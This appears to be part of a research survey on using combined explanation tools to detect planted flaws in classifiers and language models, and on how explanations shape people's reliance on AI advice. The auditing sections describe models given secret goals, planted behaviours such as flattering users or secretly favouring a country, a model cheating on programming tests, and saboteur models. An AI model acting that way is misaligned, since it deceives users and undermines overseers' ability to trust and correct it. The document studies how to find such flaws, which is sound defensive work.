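Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, did test a combination of tools, also on images. They planted 12 triggers in an image classifier, such as a smiley sticker that made it label images as bullfrogs. Their nine tools generate or assemble images that push the classifier towards a chosen class, so the user needs no data containing the trigger. Ten groups of 100 people tried to pick the right trigger from eight options. Nine groups each saw the output of a different tool, and the tenth saw the output of all nine.

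No single tool helped people succeed more than half the time. The group with all nine tools did best, but its lead was not statistically significant. No tool worked for triggers that changed the style of the whole image, for example to look like wood grain. The multiple-choice format made the task easier than a real search, since the right answer was on the list. On the other hand, the nine tools all work in broadly similar ways, and tools from different families might overlap less.

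### Planted shortcuts in text

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues ran a comparable test of feature ranking alone on text classifiers. They made up new tokens, inserted them into copies of film reviews and online comments, and set the labels according to a rule. In the simplest rule, one token determined the label. In another, the token counted only if a second one was also present, and in a third, the order of two tokens determined the label. Classifiers trained on this data were almost 100 percent accurate on texts where only the rule predicted the label, while classifiers trained on the original data performed at chance. The researchers therefore knew which tokens a good ranking should put at the top.

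They measured the share of these tokens that ranked in the top one or two places, depending on whether the rule used one token or two. The table shows the range across nine combinations of dataset and rule, for BERT and for an LSTM, an older type of network.

| Ranking method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–1.00 |
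| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29–0.59 | 0.67–1.00 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.59–1.00 | 0.66–1.00 |

The size of the gradient worked very well for BERT, but a developer who used it on an LSTM would often miss half of a two-token rule. Averaging the numbers in BERT's gradient, instead of measuring its overall size, cut the score to between 0.34 and 0.46. Bastings and colleagues point out that *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* used averaged scores. The single rankings that its hybrid beat may therefore have been weaker than they could have been, although a better configuration might also have improved the hybrid.

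These results are more encouraging than those for X-rays, but they match only the known-signal measure. Every test text contained the shortcut, and the researchers chose the type of shortcut before choosing a ranking method. The inserted tokens would also stand out to any reader, whereas a developer who sees "charger" near the top of a ranking may not suspect a problem.

A program can instead propose flaws to check, as the UNMASK system of Ravuru and Srivastava does. In a dataset of toxic comments, it found ten patterns linked to the labels. Six of these involved words for demographic groups and together covered six of the eight groups that the dataset's creators had annotated, although the system had no access to those annotations. A simpler search for single words associated with a label returned only insults. But UNMASK can only find patterns that a short program can test for, which rules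 out topic and style. If a classifier had learned to penalize a formal tone, UNMASK would miss it, much as the style triggers in images went unnoticed.

### Audits with several tools

Since 2025, researchers have run larger searches for planted flaws in language models, often with an AI agent as the investigator. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an agent that could chat with a model, examine its internal representations and search its training data. The model had a goal that its developers had trained it to keep secret. The agent found the goal in 13 percent of its runs, and it tended to stick to its early hypotheses. To counter this, the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42 percent.

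The interpretability tools and the training-data search were both key to finding the goal. They roughly correspond to probing and example-based explanation, so this is some evidence that the two kinds of method can work together. In one investigation, the agent used the interpretability tools to hypothesize that a model recommended bottled water too often. It then asked for travel advice about Switzerland, and the model suggested packing bottled water. An outside auditor would need access to the model's internals and training data to use this approach. Anthropic also developed and tested the agent on the same hidden-goal model, so the success rates may be inflated.

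*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured what each tool adds. An agent investigated 56 language models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring one country's interests. The agent could always chat with the model, and the researchers added one tool at a time. The agent made ten guesses at the end and succeeded if any was right.

| Tool added to chat | Access needed | Success rate |
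|---|---|---|
| None | Chat | 35.5% |
| Many continuations of raw text | Control over the unformatted input | 58.0% |
| Many simulated user messages | Control over the unformatted input | 53.2% |
| Many answers with a chosen opening | Control over the start of the answer | 51.6% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | Internal representations | 22.3% |

The three best tools did not require access to the model's internals. They sampled a wide variety of text, which made the flaw more likely to show up even if the agent did not already suspect it.

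The steering tool made the agent worse at finding flaws. It often caused models to output false admissions of faults, and the agent spent time following them up. A misleading second method can therefore reduce the number of discoveries, which the overlap calculation does not allow for. In other cases the agent had good evidence but failed to use it well. One model cheated on programming tests, and a tool for reading its representations found features related to the format of programming contests. The agent still asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating.

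A better version of a tool can make audits more successful. The easiest models to audit in *AuditBench* were those that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. On two groups of these models, *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports success rates of 83 to 91 percent with an improved steering tool, compared with 42 to 44 percent without steering. Even so, Barez and colleagues describe getting exceptional gains from internal tools as an open challenge.

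In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) ran the test closest to a text classifier. They trained 720 small language models to answer yes or no to a description with ten fields, such as a car's colour and horsepower. Each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of the fields. Another language model, the investigator, saw ten of the decisions and had to predict others. When the models had not been trained to explain themselves, the investigator was right 75.0 percent of the time without tools and 79.7 percent with the best gradient-based ranking. Tools that read the models' internal states did not reliably help.

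Zhong and colleagues then had an AI agent spend about 25 hours looking for a better method. It tried 78 variants, many of which combined several signals. On the models that decided whether to buy a car, the best variant scored 82.7 percent, compared with 80.7 for the best single tool. On other topics it scored 80.6, compared with 79.2. These gains are mostly within the margin of error, and some may come from better prompts rather than from combining signals. This is one of the few direct comparisons between a combination and its best component. The improvement was small at most, even though the investigator already had a list of the ten fields that could matter.

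Combining evidence can also hide signs of a flaw. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a researcher had two hours to identify the saboteurs among five models, using about 2,100 test conversations that an AI agent had held with each. The researcher correctly identified all three saboteurs and both harmless models. The agent's overall reports and average scores exposed only one saboteur, even though its notes on individual conversations almost always flagged the sabotage. The researcher found the other two by reading the most suspicious conversations. This was easier than finding an unknown flaw, because the researcher knew to look for sabotage and the models had not been trained to hide it.

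*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that relies less on guesswork. An auditor retrains a limited number of the model's parameters on a small, fixed set of prompts and answers, which can reveal hidden behaviours. The auditor does not need to know what triggers a behaviour or use training examples that closely resemble it. However, the auditor needs permission to retrain the model, and the method still needs testing against other auditing tools.

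## Effects of combined explanations on people's decisions

Most people who use a classifier are deciding whether to accept its label for a particular case, not auditing it. Understanding the classifier does not guarantee a good decision, so decisions need to be tested separately. For example, a moderator may know that the charger classifier overrates reviews that open with "No", and still accept a wrong label at the end of a long shift or fail to notice that the current review opens that way.

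### Before and after advice

Researchers call accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice "appropriate reliance". Someone who accepts a wrong label might have made the same mistake alone, so studies often ask for one decision before the advice and another after it. Two rates then describe how the person used the advice:

AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice / all wrong first answers followed by right advice

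self-reliance = right first answers kept despite wrong advice / all right first answers followed by wrong advice

Suppose a moderator judges 100 reviews as genuine or fake, then sees a classifier's labels. The labels differ from the moderator's judgments on 30 reviews. The classifier is correct on 20 of these and the moderator on 10.

| | Label only | Label and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the right label | 10 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
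| Kept the right answer | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Net change in right answers | +8 | +10 |

With explanations, the moderator ends up with two more right answers but is worse at telling good advice from bad. When shown only the label, the moderator switches to the classifier's answer 50 percent of the time when it is right and 20 percent when it is wrong, a gap of 30 points. With explanations, the rates are 80 and 60 percent, a gap of 20 points, and the moderator gives up six right answers instead of two. Accuracy rises only because the classifier is right in most disagreements.

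*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes three main approaches to measuring appropriate reliance, including this one, and notes that research on their validity across domains is limited.

### Birds and their lookalikes

Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, used these measures to test a combination of feature ranking and examples. They asked 274 people to name the birds in 12 photographs, with a reference picture of each species. After each answer, participants saw a neural network's suggestion, which was right for 7 of the 12 photographs, and could change their answer.

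One group saw only the suggestion. A second also saw a SHAP heatmap of the photograph, and a third saw the two training photographs most similar to it in the network's internal representations. The fourth group saw those two training photographs with SHAP applied to them.

| Explanation | First accuracy | Final accuracy | AI reliance | Self-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7% | 66.9% | 41.1% | 88.8% |
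| Heatmap | 61.4% | 65.5% | 33.1% | 83.7% |
| Similar photographs | 58.1% | 65.4% | 49.0% | 79.3% |
| Combined | 57.8% | 63.4% | 50.4% | 72.7% |

No style of explanation significantly improved reliance compared with showing the suggestion alone. The two groups that saw similar photographs, pooled together, had self-reliance 1.0 to 24.6 points lower than the group without explanations (95 percent interval) and AI reliance 0.3 to 32.9 points higher than the heatmap group (99 percent interval). The photographs seem to have made people more willing to follow the network whether it was right or wrong. The combined group kept the fewest right answers, but not significantly fewer than the group that saw photographs without heatmaps. Individual scores were imprecise because each person saw only five wrong suggestions.

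In a second task, participants used the explanations to guess what the network had predicted for four new photographs. When the network was wrong and both retrieved photographs showed the species it had predicted, people who saw examples scored 33.6 points (±21) higher than those who saw heatmaps. When the network was right but only one retrieved photograph matched its prediction, they scored 29.1 points (±24) lower. Examples were therefore easier to interpret only when they matched the prediction well, and even then only in a narrow sense. Two photographs of a crow help people guess that the network predicted "crow", but also make "crow" look like the right answer when it isn't. Casolin and colleagues question whether the task measured interpretability, because people could work out what the network had predicted without knowing why.

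The explanations were chained, with SHAP taking the retrieved photographs as its input. The heatmaps showed which parts of each neighbour mattered for classifying it, which is not necessarily why the network treated it as similar to the new bird. The researchers also tried to give every group roughly equivalent information, so that only the style of explanation would differ. This allowed a fair comparison of styles, but it was a weak test of whether explanations can supply information that the others lack, because the combination had little to add.

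The retrieved photographs had no labels. Chen and colleagues showed examples with their correct answers, and those examples did help people resist wrong advice. The presence of correct answers may explain much of the difference.

### The label or the explanation?

A study of decisions also has to separate the benefit of an explanation from the benefit of seeing the predicted label. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018) did this for text. Crowdworkers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive, with help from a linear classifier that was 87 percent accurate. Each condition had 80 people, and each person judged 20 reviews.

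| Help | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 51.1% |
| Label | 61.9% |
| Label and two similar training reviews | 69.7% |
| Label and highlighted words | 72.5% |
| Label and a statement that the classifier is 87% accurate | 74.6% |

The label alone added 10.8 points, and the highlights added another 10.6. But people without help did no better than chance, so anything that made them follow the classifier more often was bound to raise their accuracy. With highlights, they followed it 78.7 percent of the time. Someone who followed it that often at random would score

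0.787 × 0.87 + 0.213 × 0.13 = 0.712

or 71.2 percent, barely below the actual 72.5. Almost all of the gain can therefore come from agreeing more, without any better sense of when the classifier was wrong. Highlighting random words also made people follow it significantly more than the label alone did, 73.4 percent of the time.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalysed these data and distinguished two kinds of loss: those from following the classifier too often or too rarely, and those from not knowing when to follow it. Losses of the first kind were about the same with highlights as with the accuracy statement. Losses of the second kind were smaller with the accuracy statement, although it explained nothing about any particular review.

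Lai and Tan always paired the label with a single explanation. They did not test highlights and similar reviews together.

### Highlights inside the evidence

*What can AI do for me?* (Feng and Boyd-Graber, 2018) varied the combination of explanations shown to players in a quiz game. Each question appears word by word, and players interrupt when they think they know the answer. The computer answers by finding the most relevant training text. Players could see its ten best guesses with scores, highlighted words in the question, and snippets of relevant training texts (called "evidence"). The researchers switched each aid on or off at random, giving eight combinations. Thirty quiz enthusiasts answered 1,983 questions, and 30 crowdworkers answered 600.

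The analysis estimated how much each combination improved accuracy, allowing for the player and the question, then compared each pair of aids with the sum of its parts:

extra effect = effect(highlights and evidence) − effect(highlights) − effect(evidence)

Highlights and evidence each helped both groups. Combining them gave the enthusiasts an extra benefit beyond the two separate effects, but gave the crowdworkers no such extra benefit. Testing for an extra benefit is stricter than mitigation requires, because two helpful aids without one still work better together than either does alone. The result is therefore some of the best evidence that combining explanations can help people decide, although the paper does not report how many more questions a player would get right.

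When highlights and snippets were both on, matching words were highlighted in the snippets as well as in the question, so players could quickly see how the two were connected. One question described an essay whose author refused to pay a poll tax, and a snippet about Thoreau contained the same highlighted words. Three enthusiasts who saw this evidence answered correctly before the question was half over, while nobody without it answered correctly until 72 percent of the way through. The aids could also mislead players. Three enthusiasts rejected the computer's correct guess, Copernicus, after seeing a snippet which said that the preface to his book was "not actually by him".

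Crowdworkers without aids answered much later than the enthusiasts. With aids they answered at about the same point, but less accurately, and Feng and Boyd-Graber concluded that the crowdworkers trusted the computer too much. Expertise may not be the only reason for the difference between the groups, since the enthusiasts competed against one another and the crowdworkers played alone. The evidence panel in the paper's example names the computer's top guess, so some of the benefit of the evidence may have come from seeing an answer. The players gave no answer before seeing the aids, so the study cannot show how often the aids led them to abandon a right one.

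### Dashboards, chats and split advice

Two newer experiments compare showing people only a model's advice with showing them more information, though neither uses a text classifier. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, asked 306 people to judge loan applications before and after seeing a model's advice. Most participants could consult five kinds of explanation, including SHAP scores, the smallest change that would reverse the prediction, and a tool for testing altered applications. Some viewed these explanations in a dashboard and others in a chat.

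| Interface | Final accuracy | AI reliance | Self-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 62% | 35% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 65% | 50% | 29% |
| Scripted chat | 67% | 60% | 23% |
| Chat run by a language model | 63% | 48% | 11% |

Accuracy did not differ significantly, but self-reliance was significantly lower with every interface that offered explanations. It was lowest with the language model, and the features its users named as important matched SHAP's ranking less well than those named by other users. A second scripted chat, which steered people towards the features behind their own first decision, did not improve reliance over the ordinary scripted chat.

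He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand the model better than they do. The study shows that offering five kinds of explanation can increase overreliance, but not that five are worse than one, because no group had only one kind.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when people see several assessments of the same case. 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from a language model that was right 75 percent of the time. Some saw only the model's overall verdict, while others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications. Half of each group also received written explanations.

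People who saw all the explanations followed right advice 77.4 percent of the time, compared with 67.8 percent for those who saw only the overall verdict. But they rejected wrong advice less often, 35.4 percent of the time compared with 43.8 percent. The difference between how often people followed right advice and how often they followed wrong advice was therefore similar in the two groups, at 12.8 percentage points with the explanations and 11.6 without. Accuracy was higher with the explanations, at 66.9 percent compared with 61.8 percent, but still below the 75 percent that people would have scored by always agreeing with the advice.

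The separate verdicts changed people's behaviour only when they matched, and conflicting verdicts did not make people more cautious. People treated a match as confirmation, even though the researchers had chosen the cars so that the overall verdict was equally accurate either way. A word ranking, a probe and a set of training examples that all point to negation could reassure a user in the same way, even if the classifier's label is wrong.

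### Why the results conflict

Explanations can help people judge advice better in some tasks. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found opposite results for two tasks. In the first, 27 people solved visual puzzles in stages. Their accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 percent when they saw the AI's answer. Then seeing a heatmap or a written explanation increased their confidence but not their accuracy, which was 48.8 percent.

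In the second task, 80 people answered logic questions from a law school entrance test. Those who saw only the AI's answer got 48.5 percent right, while those who also saw a language model's explanation got 72.5 percent. The people who saw the explanation accepted more of the AI's right answers (89.2 percent, compared with 62.5) and corrected more of its wrong ones (47.5 percent, compared with 27.5). With 20 people per group, the exact figures are uncertain, but both differences are consistent with more appropriate reliance on the AI.

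One possible reason is the effort of checking. A reader can compare a written argument with a logic question line by line, which is harder with a visual puzzle. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) proposes that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit. In its experiments, explanations reduced overreliance when the task was hard, but overreliance increased when the explanations were harder to understand. Paying people more for right answers also reduced overreliance.

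On this account, a second explanation helps if it makes checking quicker and hurts if it only adds to what people have to read. This fits the quiz study, where highlights made the snippets faster to use, and the bird study, where heatmaps made the photographs busier, but neither study measured effort. An experiment by Sun weakly supports the account. People who used the underlying evidence more tended to report relying on the AI less, while those who used its explanations more tended to report relying on it more. But sceptical people may be more inclined to look at the evidence in the first place.

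*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) cites studies that link overreliance to harder tasks and to more elaborate explanations. People may defer to the AI on hard tasks unless an explanation makes its answers easier to check. The hotel reviews were hard to judge, and the highlights did not make checking easier, because someone who cannot recognize a fake review also cannot tell whether the word "my" is a good reason to call it fake.

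In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), wrong suggestions misled people with AI experience less often than people without it (32.3 versus 40.2 percent). The most misleading format was text explanations for inexperienced people, at 73.3 percent, and bar charts for experienced people, at 59.0 percent. A display that combines formats could therefore include one that persuades each group, even when the suggestion is wrong.

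People may also take the mere presence of more explanation as a sign that the AI is competent. The clearest evidence is the random highlights on hotel reviews, which had no content to check. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) describes an earlier finding that wrong visual and wrong written explanations can doubly mislead people when they appear together. In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, however, the increase in reliance seemed to taper off with the most extreme attempts at persuasion, perhaps because participants found them unconvincing.
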